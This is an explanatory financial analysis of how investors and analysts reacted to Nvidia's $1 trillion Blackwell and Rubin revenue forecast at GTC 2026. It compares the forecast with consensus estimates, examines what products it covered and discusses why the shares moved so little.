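# Investor and analyst reaction to Nvidia's $1 trillion forecast at GTC 2026

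## What did investors know and expect before March 2026?

On 16 March 2026, at Nvidia's GTC developer conference in San Jose, chief executive Jensen Huang forecast "at least" $1 trillion of revenue from the company's newest AI chips through 2027. That was double the $500 billion through 2026 that he had announced the previous October (Axios, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang*, 2026). Analysts were expecting total revenue of $456 billion for 2027, yet the shares closed only 1.7% higher that day. Part of the reason is that investors already expected a bigger number, because Nvidia's executives had been telling them for almost four months that the $500 billion figure was too low.

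### What Nvidia sells, and to whom

Nvidia designs graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that do many calculations in parallel. It built its early business on video games, and AI developers now use its GPUs to train and run models. Its main product in 2025 was the Blackwell generation of GPUs, which followed Hopper. Nvidia planned to begin production shipments of the next generation, Rubin, in the second half of 2026. The Vera Rubin system pairs the Rubin GPU with Nvidia's own Vera processor.

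Nvidia now mainly sells systems of connected chips rather than single chips. A Grace Blackwell rack links 72 GPUs through Nvidia's own switches so that they work as one computer. Finance chief Colette Kress said in Nvidia's *Q4 2026 Earnings Call* (2026) that such systems brought in about two-thirds of data center revenue in the quarter to January 2026. Data center revenue, the most important figure in what follows, includes sales of AI chips, complete systems and the networking equipment that connects them. Networking alone brought in $11 billion that quarter.

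Kress said the top five cloud providers and hyperscalers (the largest cloud and internet companies, such as Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta) made up a little over half of Nvidia's data center revenue. The rest came from AI developers, smaller clouds, ordinary companies and governments. Government-backed projects, which Nvidia labels "sovereign AI", were worth more than $30 billion in the year to January 2026, mostly from customers in Canada, France, the Netherlands, Singapore and the UK. China contributed almost nothing. The US government had approved small sales of an older chip there, but Nvidia had earned no revenue from them and did not know whether China would allow the imports.

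Nvidia's financial year ends in late January. Fiscal 2026 ended on 25 January 2026, so it roughly matches calendar 2025. Fiscal 2027 is roughly calendar 2026, and fiscal 2028 is roughly calendar 2027. Huang's big forecasts are for calendar years, while most analysts' estimates are for fiscal years. An estimate "for 2027" can therefore mean fiscal 2027 or calendar 2027, which start about eleven months apart.

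### Guidance, consensus and visibility

Guidance is a company's formal statement of the revenue or profit margin it expects in a coming period. Nvidia gives revenue guidance one quarter ahead. On 25 February 2026 it forecast revenue of $78 billion, plus or minus 2%, for the quarter ending in April. Consensus is the average of analysts' published estimates, and it varies with the date and the firm that collects them. Nvidia's guidance was about 7% above Bloomberg's consensus of $72.8 billion, according to ThinkAdvisor's *Nvidia's Upbeat Sales Forecast Shows AI Boom Remains Strong* (2026).

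Analysts had also learned to expect more than Nvidia's guidance. For the quarter ending in January 2026, the company forecast revenue of $65 billion, with a range up to $66.3 billion. Just before the results, the analyst consensus was $66.2 billion, almost at the top of that range. S&P Global's *Nvidia post earnings review* (2026) reported actual revenue of $68.1 billion. Investors who had seen this could reasonably expect more than any figure Nvidia gave them, and a share price can reflect expectations higher than both guidance and consensus.

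Nvidia bases its long-range forecasts on "visibility", a loose term that covers both purchase orders and demand forecasts, which are plans that customers can still change. On 17 March 2026, the day after the keynote, Huang described it as "high confidence, strong visibility, demand forecast, purchase orders", as quoted in Constellation Research's *Nvidia GTC 2026* (2026). Press reports often described the October figure simply as chip orders, a reading Huang had encouraged by calling it business "on the books".

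Both of his headline figures are also cumulative totals over several years, including sales Nvidia has already made. A cumulative total can double without any increase in the growth rate because it covers another year.

### The $500 billion forecast of October 2025

Huang announced the earlier figure on 28 October 2025, at GTC in Washington, DC. According to the transcript in *NVIDIA at GTC October* (2025), he claimed "visibility into half a trillion dollars" of Blackwell and early Rubin business through 2026, excluding China. He was inconsistent about the timing. He said Nvidia had already shipped six million Blackwells "out of that", but a moment later he spoke of $500 billion in "the next five quarters", which would have put the whole sum in the future.

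Kress ruled out the second reading in Nvidia's *Q3 2026 Earnings Call* (2025), on 19 November, when she said the total covered the start of 2025 to the end of 2026. Joseph Moore, an analyst at Morgan Stanley, asked whether $150 billion of it had shipped by the October speech, and Kress confirmed it. The unit counts are consistent with this. Huang had projected 20 million Blackwell and Rubin GPUs, and the six million already shipped were 30% of that, the same share as $150 billion of $500 billion. About $350 billion was therefore still to come, spread over the last quarter of 2025 and the four quarters of 2026.

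Huang told analysts on the November call that Nvidia's share of a one-gigawatt data center was roughly $30 billion with Grace Blackwell, up from $20 billion to $25 billion with Hopper. (A gigawatt is about the output of a large nuclear reactor.) At that price, $500 billion would equip about 17 gigawatts. Kress said customers had deployed nearly nine gigawatts of Blackwell systems by February 2026.

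Analysts wanted to derive an estimate for 2026 alone from the October figure. Morningstar's *Nvidia*, a stock note on the Washington announcement, derived about $300 billion of data center revenue for calendar 2026, which was above the estimates collected by the data provider FactSet. The note does not show the subtraction, but it is easy to reconstruct. Morningstar put Blackwell revenue to date at $150 billion to $180 billion, which leaves $320 billion to $350 billion of the October figure. Data center sales were then running at about $50 billion a quarter. Subtracting one such quarter for the end of 2025 leaves $270 billion to $300 billion for 2026, with Morningstar's estimate at the top of that range. The firm raised its fair value estimate for the shares from $190 to $225.

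Others saw a much larger surprise in the disclosure. *NVIDIA marches toward $5 trillion valuation as CEO Haung delivers at GTC* (2025) called its details "murky" and cited an analyst who saw $140 billion or more of upside to data center GPU revenue over the period. The views may have differed partly because the $500 billion included networking and other system hardware, so comparing it with an estimate for GPUs alone would have overstated the surprise.

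Analysts raised their forecasts slowly at first. Two days after the speech, they expected an average of $264.9 billion in data center revenue for fiscal 2027, up from $252.4 billion in August, according to Otto's *Nvidia GTC in DC Blackwell expectations increase* (2025). Her figures come from Visible Alpha, an S&P Global service that collects analysts' forecasts. The new average was still about $35 billion below Morningstar's reading.

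### The $5 trillion valuation

The share price rose faster than the estimates. Nvidia's shares gained 5% on the day of the Washington keynote and passed $200 for the first time. The following morning, 29 October 2025, they touched $207.86. Chapman (2025) calculated in *AI chipmaker Nvidia is the first $5 trillion company* that this price, with 24.3 billion shares outstanding, made the company worth $5.05 trillion. No company had reached $5 trillion before. The shares closed at about $207, still above the price of just under $206 needed for a $5 trillion valuation.

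The forecast was likely not the only reason Nvidia's value rose to $5 trillion. In the same days, Nvidia announced a $1 billion investment in the network equipment maker Nokia, a robotaxi partnership with Uber, and plans for seven supercomputers with the US Department of Energy. Bloomberg's *Nvidia Becomes First $5 Trillion Firm as AI Rally Picks Up Steam* (2025) attributed the rise to Huang's series of deals. Bank of England officials had already warned that month that technology shares inflated by the AI boom could fall sharply, and the head of the International Monetary Fund had given a similar warning.

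### The number outgrows itself

Nvidia never published a revised total between October and March, but its executives kept hinting at one. "The number will grow," Kress said on the November call, and she named two agreements that could add to it, one with Saudi Arabia for 400,000 to 600,000 more GPUs over three years and one with the AI developer Anthropic. In early January 2026 she said that the $500 billion had definitely grown, according to SMM's *Nvidia CFO* (2026). Huang told CNBC the same week that he would not update the figure every quarter, but that new developments "should increase our expectation", according to TelecomLive's *CEO Jensen Huang confirms, Nvidia's $500 billion AI demand outlook won't …* (2026).

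On 25 February 2026, Nvidia reported fiscal 2026 revenue of $215.9 billion, up 65% on the year before, and data center revenue of $194 billion, up 68% (Nvidia, 2026). Gaming, once its main business, brought in $16 billion. On the earnings call that day, Kress said she expected revenue to rise each quarter throughout calendar 2026, "exceeding what was included in the $500 billion" forecast. She added that Nvidia had secured inventory and supply for shipments into 2027, further ahead than usual.

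Her statement was less daring than it may have sounded. Of the $350 billion outstanding in October, the quarter to January had used up about $62 billion, which left roughly $288 billion for 2026. After the results analysts expected data center revenue of $72.6 billion in the very next quarter. Four quarters at that level come to $290 billion. Nvidia could thus have met the October forecast with no growth at all during the year, and any growth from quarter to quarter would carry it past. (The match is approximate, because data center revenue also includes some Hopper chips, which the forecast left out.)

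Analysts' average estimate of Nvidia's fiscal 2027 data center revenue had climbed to $311 billion by 23 February, according to *Nvidia earnings preview* (Otto, 2026). S&P Global put the average at $336.7 billion on 12 March, four days before the keynote. Adding that to the $194 billion Nvidia had earned in fiscal 2026 gives about $530 billion, so the consensus was already above the official figure.

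### What investors wanted from GTC

Nvidia's shares closed at $180.25 on Friday 13 March, about 13% below their close on the day of the $5 trillion milestone. At that price the company was worth roughly $4.4 trillion. Over the same months, analysts' consensus forecast for fiscal 2027 data center revenue had risen by 27%. The fall in the shares despite higher forecasts suggests that investors' doubts were about the years after 2026. Otto had attributed the weakness since November to fears that the industry was building too many data centers.

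Vivek Arya of Bank of America had raised the same worry with Huang on the February call. The biggest cloud companies' capital expenditure (spending on data centers and other long-lived assets) was heading for almost $700 billion in 2026. Arya said many investors doubted that it could grow again after that. Huang answered that he was confident in his customers' cash flow, but he gave no figure for 2027.

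Expectations for the conference varied. On the morning of the keynote, *Nvidia GTC 2026* (Sri, 2026) quoted Gene Munster, co-founder of the investment firm Deepwater Asset Management, on a "wall of worry" about slower growth in 2027, which he thought weighed more on the shares than the outlook for the next six months. Dan Ives of Wedbush Securities expected "a very bullish update" on demand from businesses. Analysts at Truist Securities expected comments on market size and growth rates that would help the shares modestly, while analysts at UBS found it "hard to see" a catalyst in the event, according to Parameter (2026). Small investors were gloomier, and sentiment about Nvidia on Stocktwits, a message board for traders, had gone from neutral to bearish within a month.

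None of these people published a target for a new cumulative total in those previews, but a minimum was easy to work out. The consensus already implied about $530 billion of data center revenue for calendar 2025 and 2026 combined. If 2027 revenue only matched 2026, the three-year total would be nearly $870 billion. An investor who believed the published estimates would therefore have expected any forecast through 2027 to be far above $500 billion, and would have judged it by how much growth it implied for 2027.

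## What did the $1 trillion cover, and how far was it above the $456 billion consensus?

If Nvidia's 2026 sales matched analysts' estimates, Huang's forecast implied about $470 billion of Blackwell and Rubin revenue in 2027. That was roughly 10% more than analysts then expected from the whole data center business that year. Comparing $1 trillion directly with $456 billion makes the gap look far wider, because the forecast covered three years and the consensus covered one. The exact gap depends on what Huang was counting, and accounts of that differed from the first day.

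### Revenue, orders or "opportunity"

Nvidia's *Transcript* (2026) of the keynote records Huang's forecast: "I see through 2027. At least $1 trillion." He had just described the earlier $500 billion as "very high confidence demand and purchase orders" and then as "an enormous amount of revenue", treating demand, orders and revenue as the same thing. After giving the new figure, he added that "we are going to be short" and that demand for computing would be much higher still.

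He also misdated the $500 billion forecast, placing it at "last year at this time" although it was less than five months old. Nvidia's *2026 Highlights* (2026), a slide deck about the conference, repeats the mistake.

News organizations used different terms for the $1 trillion. Axios called it "revenue", and Bloomberg's *Nvidia makes trillion-dollar forecast at annual product showcase* (King, 2026) called it "sales". Semafor's *Nvidia expects $1 trillion in chip orders through 2027* (2026) used "orders" in its title, and CNBC described purchase orders that Nvidia expected to receive, according to Oninvest's *Nvidia predicted $1 trillion in AI chip revenue through 2027*. Reuters' *Nvidia bets on AI inference as chip revenue opportunity hits $1 trillion* (2026) described a "revenue opportunity" that "may reach at least $1 trillion". The market news site investingLive (2026) pointed out that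 an opportunity is a weaker claim than a forecast.

The comparison with the consensus depends on whether the $1 trillion refers to orders or revenue. Nvidia generally records revenue when it delivers a product, so an order placed in late 2027 may not become revenue until 2028. If the $1 trillion were orders and Nvidia delivered $50 billion of them after the end of 2027, the revenue left for 2027 would fall from about $470 billion to about $420 billion, which is below the $456 billion consensus.

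Nvidia's live blog from the conference gives the clearest version of the forecast, at least $1 trillion "in revenue from 2025 through 2027", and the calculations below use it. This does not mean that customers had signed contracts for the whole amount, since the "visibility" Huang described the next day included demand forecasts. Dolphin Research's *NVDA (Analyst Huddle)* (2026), notes on his meeting with analysts, overstates how firm the total was by calling it "committed demand" made up of purchase orders and firm orders. MarketBeat's report on the same meeting, which mentions demand, forecasts and purchase orders, is closer to Huang's own words.

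According to the blog, the $1 trillion also included 2025, when Nvidia had already earned most of $194 billion in data center revenue. Some reports assumed that the whole amount was still to come. investingLive treated it as a two-year total for 2026 and 2027 and judged it "ambitious but plausible". National Technology News' *Nvidia CEO Huang predicts $1tn in AI chip revenue at product showcase* made the same assumption and compared the figure with analysts' forecasts of about $835 billion for fiscal 2027 and 2028 combined. That comparison puts Nvidia's forecast about $165 billion above the consensus, but the $835 billion excludes 2025.

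### Which products counted

Huang told financial analysts on 17 March that the figure covered "only Blackwell and Rubin", according to Constellation Research. He excluded Rubin Ultra, the planned successor to the first Rubin chips, and Feynman, the generation after that. He also excluded Vera processors sold on their own and systems that use technology from Groq, a chip startup. He wanted the figure to be consistent with his earlier forecast, which he gave when Nvidia was not selling Groq-based systems or stand-alone processors. He added that the number was approximate, "not 94 digits of accuracy".

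Morningstar wrote in its note on the conference that the $1 trillion also excluded storage racks and the older Hopper chips, which Nvidia had sold mostly in 2025.

Excluding Feynman hardly matters, because Reuters reported that Nvidia expected to launch it in 2028, after the forecast period ends. Excluding Rubin Ultra could matter more, because Morningstar thought it would probably arrive in the second half of 2027. Many customers would presumably buy it in place of Rubin, and those sales would count toward Nvidia's revenue but not Huang's total. Blackwell and Rubin sales could therefore fall somewhat short of $1 trillion without any weakness in Nvidia's business.

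Groq-based systems are more of an addition. Groq designs chips for inference, which means running a trained AI model to answer requests. Reuters reported that Nvidia licensed Groq's technology for $17 billion in December 2025. In the combined system, Rubin chips process the user's request and Groq chips generate the reply. King reported that Nvidia planned to start selling these systems in the second half of 2026.

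Nvidia told analysts that its new products, which include Groq systems, stand-alone processors and storage, could together increase the opportunity by 25% to 50%, according to Quartr's *NVIDIA (NVDA) GTC Financial Analyst Q&A summary* (2026). Groq alone could add 25%, because Nvidia expected customers to use it for about a quarter of their inference work, which would raise their spending on computing by that much.

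The extra 25% to 50% should be applied only to the roughly $470 billion left for 2027, because Nvidia had already sold a large part of the $1 trillion before the new products existed. That would add about $120 billion to $235 billion, whereas applying the percentages to the full $1 trillion would wrongly suggest a total of up to $1.5 trillion by the end of 2027. Even the smaller addition is probably too high for a first full year on sale, since Morningstar understood Nvidia's estimate for Groq to describe its share of the work "over time". Huang expected less from stand-alone processors, which he called a multi-billion-dollar business.

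### Was networking included?

In Constellation Research's and MarketBeat's reports, Huang's list of exclusions did not include networking equipment. But Reuters reported on 17 March that the estimate left out both networking chips and the Groq-based processors (Nellis and Cherney, 2026, *Nvidia sales opportunity for Blackwell, Rubin chips more than $1 trillion*).

If Huang had left networking out of the forecast, $1 trillion of chips would correspond to more than $1.2 trillion of data center revenue. Networking brought in $14.8 billion of Nvidia's $75.2 billion in data center revenue in the quarter to April 2026, or almost 20%, according to Fortune (2026). In the previous quarter its share was between 17% and 18%.

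The $1 trillion probably included networking. Huang said he had kept to the scope of the October forecast, which included it. Nvidia's accounts also support this. Kress had confirmed that about $150 billion of the $500 billion had shipped by late October 2025. In the nine months to that point, Nvidia's entire data center business, including networking and Hopper, brought in about $132 billion. Kress's count started a few weeks earlier, which explains some of the difference, but revenue without networking would have been much further from $150 billion.

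Analysts also seem to have counted networking as part of the total. If networking were extra, the forecast would have been more than $250 billion above the consensus, but JPMorgan's analysts put the excess at only $50 billion to $70 billion. Nellis and Cherney may have meant networking equipment that Nvidia sells separately from its Blackwell and Rubin systems, though their short report does not make that distinction. The calculations below include networking in the total.

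### What the $456 billion measured

The $456 billion was an estimate of Nvidia's total revenue for 2027. It is unclear which data provider compiled it or on what date, but other estimates from the same month show which financial year it fits.

The $835 billion that National Technology News cited came from S&P Global's Capital IQ data service and covered fiscal 2027 and fiscal 2028. Visible Alpha's average estimate for fiscal 2027 data center revenue was $336.7 billion. S&P Global reported that data center sales made up 91.5% of Nvidia's revenue in the quarter to January 2026. At that share, total revenue for fiscal 2027 would be about $368 billion, which leaves about $467 billion of the $835 billion for fiscal 2028.

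The $456 billion is within 3% of that, a normal difference between two providers. It must refer to fiscal 2028 or calendar 2027, because it is far too high for fiscal 2027. Those two periods share eleven months, so which one it is makes little difference here.

The consensus needs a larger correction because it covers total revenue, which includes gaming, cars and professional graphics. Huang's $1 trillion excludes all three. If data center sales stayed at 91.5% of the total, they would make up $417 billion of the $456 billion. If Nvidia's other businesses instead stayed at their latest level of about $5.8 billion a quarter, they would bring in $23 billion a year, leaving $433 billion for data centers. The midpoint, $425 billion, is a reasonable estimate of what analysts expected from data centers in 2027.

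### How much was left for 2027

Blackwell and Rubin revenue in 2027 equals $1 trillion minus revenue from the same products in 2025 and 2026. When Huang spoke, 2025 was over and 2026 had barely begun, so the 2027 figure depends mostly on the estimate for 2026.

The table shows four cases. For simplicity, it treats Nvidia's financial years as calendar years and uses the full $194 billion of data center revenue for 2025, including Hopper. The second row uses the consensus for 2026.

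| Revenue in 2025 and 2026 | Left for 2027 | Growth in 2027 | Difference from $425 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| $500 billion | $500 billion | 63% | +$75 billion |
| $531 billion (consensus) | $469 billion | 39% | +$44 billion |
| $550 billion | $450 billion | 26% | +$25 billion |
| $600 billion | $400 billion | −1% | −$25 billion |

The $1 trillion is consistent with both the first and last rows. The first row uses the October forecast unchanged, although Kress had already said that Nvidia would exceed it. In the last row, Nvidia's sales stop growing in 2027.

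The total in the table is fixed at $1 trillion, so every extra dollar in 2026 leaves one less for 2027. An investor who expected Nvidia to beat the 2026 estimates, as it usually did, could therefore calculate that Huang was forecasting less for 2027 than analysts were. That conclusion follows from the $1 trillion figure, but it is a strange one to draw because Huang forecast "at least" that much.

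Subtracting $194 billion for 2025 leaves $806 billion of the forecast for 2026 and 2027 combined. Analysts expected about $762 billion of data center revenue over those two years, $337 billion in 2026 and $425 billion in 2027. The forecast was $44 billion, or about 6%, higher, however the $806 billion is split between the years.

Huang's forecast doubled his October figure of $500 billion, but it contained little news because published estimates already included all but $44 billion of the increase. King wrote the same day that the outlook was not "a major acceleration in sales growth".

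If the consensus for 2026 was right, data center revenue would rise by 74% that year, and the $1 trillion forecast implied a further rise of 39% in 2027, compared with the roughly 26% analysts expected. The forecast was therefore better than the published estimates, but it still implied that the growth rate would fall by almost half.

The $1 trillion forecast required more growth than the October forecast, which Nvidia could by then meet with almost no further growth. To reach $806 billion over the eight quarters of fiscal 2027 and fiscal 2028, Nvidia needed an average of just over $100 billion a quarter, while analysts expected $72.6 billion for the quarter then under way. Growth of about 9% every quarter from $72.6 billion would be enough, giving roughly $333 billion in fiscal 2027, almost exactly the consensus, and $473 billion in fiscal 2028. By comparison, analysts expected data center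 revenue to grow by 17% in the quarter to April.

### JPMorgan and Morningstar

JPMorgan and Morningstar appeared to interpret the forecast very differently. JPMorgan's analysts, led by Harlan Sur, estimated that it implied "at least" $50 billion to $70 billion more data center revenue in 2026 and 2027 than the consensus, according to GMT8 Press' *Wall Street re-evaluates AI prospects* (2026). Morningstar thought it implied "much more than" $500 billion of data center revenue in fiscal 2028 alone, which was also above the consensus.

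JPMorgan's figure was the amount by which revenue over two years would exceed other analysts' estimates, while Morningstar's was the full revenue for a single year. If 2026 revenue matches the consensus and all of JPMorgan's excess falls in 2027, adding that $50–70 billion to the $425 billion estimate gives $475–495 billion, so the two firms' figures are closer than they first seem.

JPMorgan's range is also close to the $44 billion calculated above, and Hopper could account for the difference. Some of the $194 billion that Nvidia earned from data centers in fiscal 2026 came from Hopper chips, which do not count toward the $1 trillion, so subtracting the whole amount takes off too much. If Hopper brought in $10 billion to $20 billion, the excess rises to between $54 billion and $64 billion, inside JPMorgan's range. But the excess shrinks to $26 billion if the 2025 figure is instead $212 billion,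 the sum of Kress's count of $150 billion shipped by October and the $62 billion of the following quarter.

Morningstar's reading needs more generous assumptions. An exact $1 trillion leaves over $500 billion for 2027 only if 2026 is weaker than analysts expected. Morningstar's estimate for 2026 from the previous October, $300 billion, leaves $506 billion, which is hardly "much more". Morningstar also expected a "stellar" fiscal 2027, which would reduce the remainder further.

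Adding the excluded products closes the gap. Morningstar was estimating all data center revenue, and it warned that the excluded products "might not be immaterial". If Rubin Ultra, Groq systems and the rest added 10% to the $469 billion, data center revenue in 2027 would be about $516 billion. If they added 25%, the low end of the range Nvidia gave for its new products, the total would be $586 billion. Morningstar's note does not include a calculation, so this is only one way to reach its conclusion.

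The same exclusions suggest that JPMorgan's estimate was cautious. Analysts' estimates of data center revenue cover everything Nvidia sells to data centers, so any 2027 estimate that included Rubin Ultra or Groq systems covered more products than Huang's total. Comparing the two understates how far Huang's total exceeded the consensus. If the consensus included $30 billion of such products, for example, the like-for-like excess would be $74 billion instead of $44 billion.

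### What "at least" adds

Both readings also depend on how seriously one takes the words "at least". Because the forecast was only slightly above the consensus, a final total of $1.05 trillion, 5% more than forecast, would more than double the excess over analysts' estimates, from $44 billion to $94 billion.

Several analysts thought an increase of that kind was likely. Chris Caso of Wolfe Research argued that the figure already offered "pretty healthy upside" to estimates for 2027, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Wolfe Research* (2026), which added that customers were still signing deals for that year. JPMorgan expected more orders over the following six to nine months. In Nvidia's slide deck, one firm's analysts call the $1 trillion "explicitly a floor", and another's describe the outlook for 2027 as "well above the Street", meaning above the consensus. (Nvidia chose these quotations, so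 they are not a fair sample of opinion.)

Huang told analysts that the number would grow "by definition" because Nvidia would keep winning and shipping new business until the end of 2027, MarketBeat reported. The October forecast supports this view, since analysts' estimates for the period it covered had risen to about 6% above it within five months. A similar overshoot on $1 trillion would be $60 billion.

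But a minimum for demand does not guarantee the same minimum for revenue. When Huang said Nvidia was "going to be short," he meant that customers would want more computing power than it could supply. That extra demand adds to 2027 revenue only if Nvidia and its suppliers can build the systems before the year ends.

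## How did Nvidia's shares react, and why so little?

Nvidia's shares rose 1.7% to close at $183.22 on 16 March 2026, while chip stocks in general rose about 2%. The shares had lost that gain by Thursday. The most likely reason for the small move is that the forecast was only slightly better than published estimates. Doubts about growth after 2027 probably contributed too, but share prices alone cannot show how much.

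### From the keynote to mid-April

The shares opened that Monday at $182.97, up 1.5%, before Huang spoke. After he gave the forecast, they reached $188.88, a gain of 4.8%. They quickly lost that advance and closed below their price at the start of the presentation, according to Sherwood News' *Nvidia keeps giving Wall Street everything it wants — without getting rewarded* (2026). Briefing.com's *Stock Market Update* (2026) recorded that the gain was back to 1.5% by 3:35 p.m. in New York. The day's rise therefore came before the keynote, and the decline from the start of the speech to the close was small.

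The gain of $2.97 a share added roughly $72 billion to Nvidia's market value, more than the company's revenue in the quarter to January but small compared with its total value of $4.4 trillion. At the day's high, the gain had been about $210 billion.

The table compares Nvidia with the Nasdaq Composite, an index dominated by technology companies, and with a fund that holds US-listed chip stocks. Nvidia's prices come from Stock Alarm (2026) and the fund's from Stoculator's *iShares Semiconductor ETF (SOXX) NASDAQ* (2026). The last two rows show the change from the close on Friday 13 March, $180.25.

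| Date | Nvidia close | Nvidia | Nasdaq | Chip fund |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 March | $183.22 | +1.65% | +1.22% | +1.96% |
| 17 March | $181.93 | −0.70% | +0.47% | +0.72% |
| 18 March | $180.40 | −0.84% | −1.46% | −0.58% |
| 19 March | $178.56 | −1.02% | −0.28% | +0.56% |
| 20 March | $172.70 | −3.28% | −2.01% | −2.26% |
| Week to 20 March | $172.70 | −4.19% | −2.07% | +0.36% |
| 13 March to 16 April | $198.35 | +10.04% | +9.04% | +22.53% |

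Nvidia's shares did slightly better than the Nasdaq on the day of the keynote and slightly worse than the chip fund. Over the week they lost twice as much as the Nasdaq, while the chip fund rose slightly. They kept falling until 30 March, when they closed at $165.17, their lowest close since July 2025 according to StockCharts' *Semiconductors Explode Higher*. By 16 April they were 10% above their level before the conference, about the same gain as the Nasdaq's and less than half the chip fund's.

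### War, oil and interest rates

The United States was at war with Iran in March 2026, and the disruption to shipping through the Strait of Hormuz had pushed oil above $100 a barrel the week before GTC. Investors feared that expensive oil would raise inflation and delay interest rate cuts. If these fears drove Nvidia's share price, it should have risen and fallen with the rest of the market.

On 16 March, oil fell 5.4% after a report that the US government was planning a coalition to escort ships through the strait, and all eleven sectors of the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, rose (Briefing.com, 16 March 2026). It was the US market's best day since the war began, according to Associated Press' *How major US stock indexes fared Monday 3/16/2026* (2026). The war news therefore helps explain why Nvidia rose that day, but not why it rose so little. Without the fall in oil prices, the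 shares might well have closed lower.

The explanation fits two of the later days better. On 18 March the Federal Reserve left interest rates unchanged, and its chair, Jerome Powell, said officials had discussed a possible increase. Briefing.com also cited a jump in wholesale prices as a reason for that day's losses. Associated Press' *How major US stock indexes fared Friday 3/20/2026* (2026) reported that oil climbed again on 20 March and hopes of a rate cut collapsed. Nvidia fell with the market on both days.

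But Nvidia's shares fell on 17 and 19 March while the chip fund rose. Briefing.com attributed the 17 March fall to profit-taking after the conference. If Nvidia had matched the Nasdaq, it would have lost about 2% over the week, so roughly half of its loss needs another explanation.

### A misread headline

investingLive suggested on the day that the first jump came "perhaps" from trading algorithms that mistook the cumulative total for annual revenue. A mistake like that should produce a sharp rise and a quick reversal, and this is what happened.

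A 4.8% rise was small if traders thought Nvidia had forecast revenue of $1 trillion a year, which would have been more than double what analysts expected for 2027. Either few traders misread the figure or others sold to them almost at once. investingLive gave no trading records to support its guess.

The spike could also have happened without any misreading. *Nvidia's $1 Trillion Projection Is Surprisingly Bad News for Investors* (DePorre, 2026) described traders who bought on the headline and sold once they worked out that the forecast was only about 7% above expectations. Even if there was a misreading, it would explain only the spike, not the closing price.

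### A number investors already expected

If the share price already reflected a forecast close to $1 trillion, the announcement should have moved it very little. Analysts expected about $965 billion of data center revenue over the three years, according to a Wall Street Journal article by Dan Gallagher that Low (2026) reposted in *Why Nvidia's Stock Has Flatlined Since Its $1 Trillion Forecast*. By that estimate, the forecast was $35 billion, or less than 4%, above the consensus. DePorre's 7% figure implies a gap of about $65 billion.

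Such a surprise is worth little to a company of Nvidia's size. Nvidia's gross margin, the share of revenue left after production costs, was more than 70%. An extra $35 billion to $65 billion of revenue would thus bring in about $25 billion to $45 billion of gross profit, which is at most about 1% of Nvidia's market value, even before other costs and tax. If investors had instead raised their forecasts for every later year in the same proportion, the shares should have gained something like 4% to 7%. The day's high fits the second case and the close is nearer to the first. (This is a rough comparison, because the whole market was rising as well.)

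Several analysts found the figure largely unsurprising. Ruben Roy of Stifel wrote that it was "validating rather than raising current estimates", as quoted in Dow Jones' *Nvidia's Jensen Huang Used To Be The Stock's Best Salesman*. Jay Goldberg of Seaport Research found it impressive in absolute terms but not far above the consensus.

Others disagreed. Wells Fargo's analysts wrote that the new total "beats the bogey", a trader's term for the unofficial figure investors are hoping for. Gene Munster of Deepwater thought demand was stronger than "even the highest expectations" and that investors were struggling to get comfortable with it, according to Asianet Newsable (2026). Investors rarely publish the numbers they hope for, so it is hard to know who was right. Still, this explanation for Monday's close has the most direct evidence, since the estimates were published before Huang spoke.

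### Slower growth in 2027

The new total covered an extra year, and Constellation Research reported that Wall Street saw the longer period as a sign of weaker-than-expected growth. If so, Nvidia should have ended the day below its pre-keynote price and behind other chip stocks. It did both, but only slightly, trailing the chip fund by 0.3 percentage points.

Raynovich (2026), in *How NVIDIA's GTC Hype Could Backfire*, supported this view with an example. If Nvidia earned $400 billion in 2026 and $500 billion in 2027, he wrote, the sum could be rounded up to $1 trillion, yet growth would have slowed. In his example it slows to 25%. But he treated the forecast as a two-year total. Including 2025 brings his figures to almost $1.1 trillion, well above what Huang had forecast.

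The forecast disappointed only investors who expected a much better 2026 than the analysts did and also took $1 trillion as close to the final total. Stacy Rasgon of Bernstein called the figure a snapshot with seven quarters still to go, according to Wallstreetcn's *Jensen Huang calls out "1 trillion"* (2026).

### Doubts about the forecast

Morningstar was surprised by what it called the "flattish" reaction and concluded that investors were skeptical of the forecast. The small move is evidence of skepticism only if the forecast was far above what investors expected, as Morningstar believed it was. But the consensus was $965 billion, close to the forecast, so the small move needs much less explanation.

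Raynovich also objected that Huang had given the number outside the formal guidance process. Patrick Moorhead of Moor Insights & Strategy, though much more favorable to Nvidia, described it as more a projection of demand than a firm revenue forecast.

Gallagher reported that Nvidia's shares were also cheaper than the S&P 500, relative to expected earnings, for the first time in more than a decade. Joseph Moore of Morgan Stanley thought investors had priced in a fall in earnings that was "not yet in evidence". The price had barely changed after the keynote, so the shares must have been about as cheap before it. The low valuation is therefore evidence of a lasting worry about Nvidia's future, but little evidence of how investors judged the $1 trillion forecast.

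An investor could believe the whole forecast and still expect sales to drop in 2028. Daniel Newman of the research firm Futurum made a similar point when he said the forecast did not fully settle whether Nvidia had "another real upside leg" beyond the AI construction boom that investors already knew about. This doubt seems more plausible than outright disbelief. It would also explain why the forecast did not stop the shares falling later that week, since Huang had given no figure for the years after 2027.

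### The size of the company

Joshua Buchalter of TD Cowen gave another explanation, largely unrelated to the forecast. He wrote that many investors in chip companies look for shares that could double, which for Nvidia would mean a market value of about $9 trillion. Investors had repeatedly told him that they saw more upside in Nvidia's suppliers.

If he was right, good news about AI demand should lift smaller chip companies more than Nvidia. This fits well with the following month, when the chip fund rose 22.5% and Nvidia rose 10%. On the day of the keynote, Micron, which makes memory chips, rose 3.7%. But memory was scarce and its price was rising, which would have helped Micron regardless of what investors thought about Nvidia's size. Briefing.com noted that AMD, a direct competitor of Nvidia, also gained more than 34% in the first half of April as analysts grew more positive about it.

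### Falls after good results

Nvidia's shares had already fallen after two sets of strong results. In November 2025 they slid from around $195 to a low of $180 the day after the company reported, a drop of almost 8%, or about $365 billion of market value. In *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang complains about stock price slide during all-hands meeting*, Tom's Hardware connected the slide with fears of an AI bubble. S&P Global (2026) attributed it to Nvidia's revenue guidance of about $65 billion, which matched the consensus but was lower than some analysts had hoped.

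Huang told employees that "the market did not appreciate" the quarter, according to a leaked account of the meeting. He complained that investors would see a bad quarter as evidence of a bubble and a great one as fueling one. Nvidia later said his message to staff was to stay focused and let the market take care of itself.

The fall in February 2026 was larger. The shares closed at $195.56 on 25 February, just before the results, then lost 5.5% the next day and another 4.2% the day after. Those two days erased about $446 billion in market value, six times the gain on the day of the GTC keynote. Nvidia did much worse than its sector, as the chip fund fell only 4.3% over the same two days. *US Stocks Pressured by Semiconductor Shares* (Alarcon, 2026) reported that investors were questioning whether customers could sustain their spending on AI.

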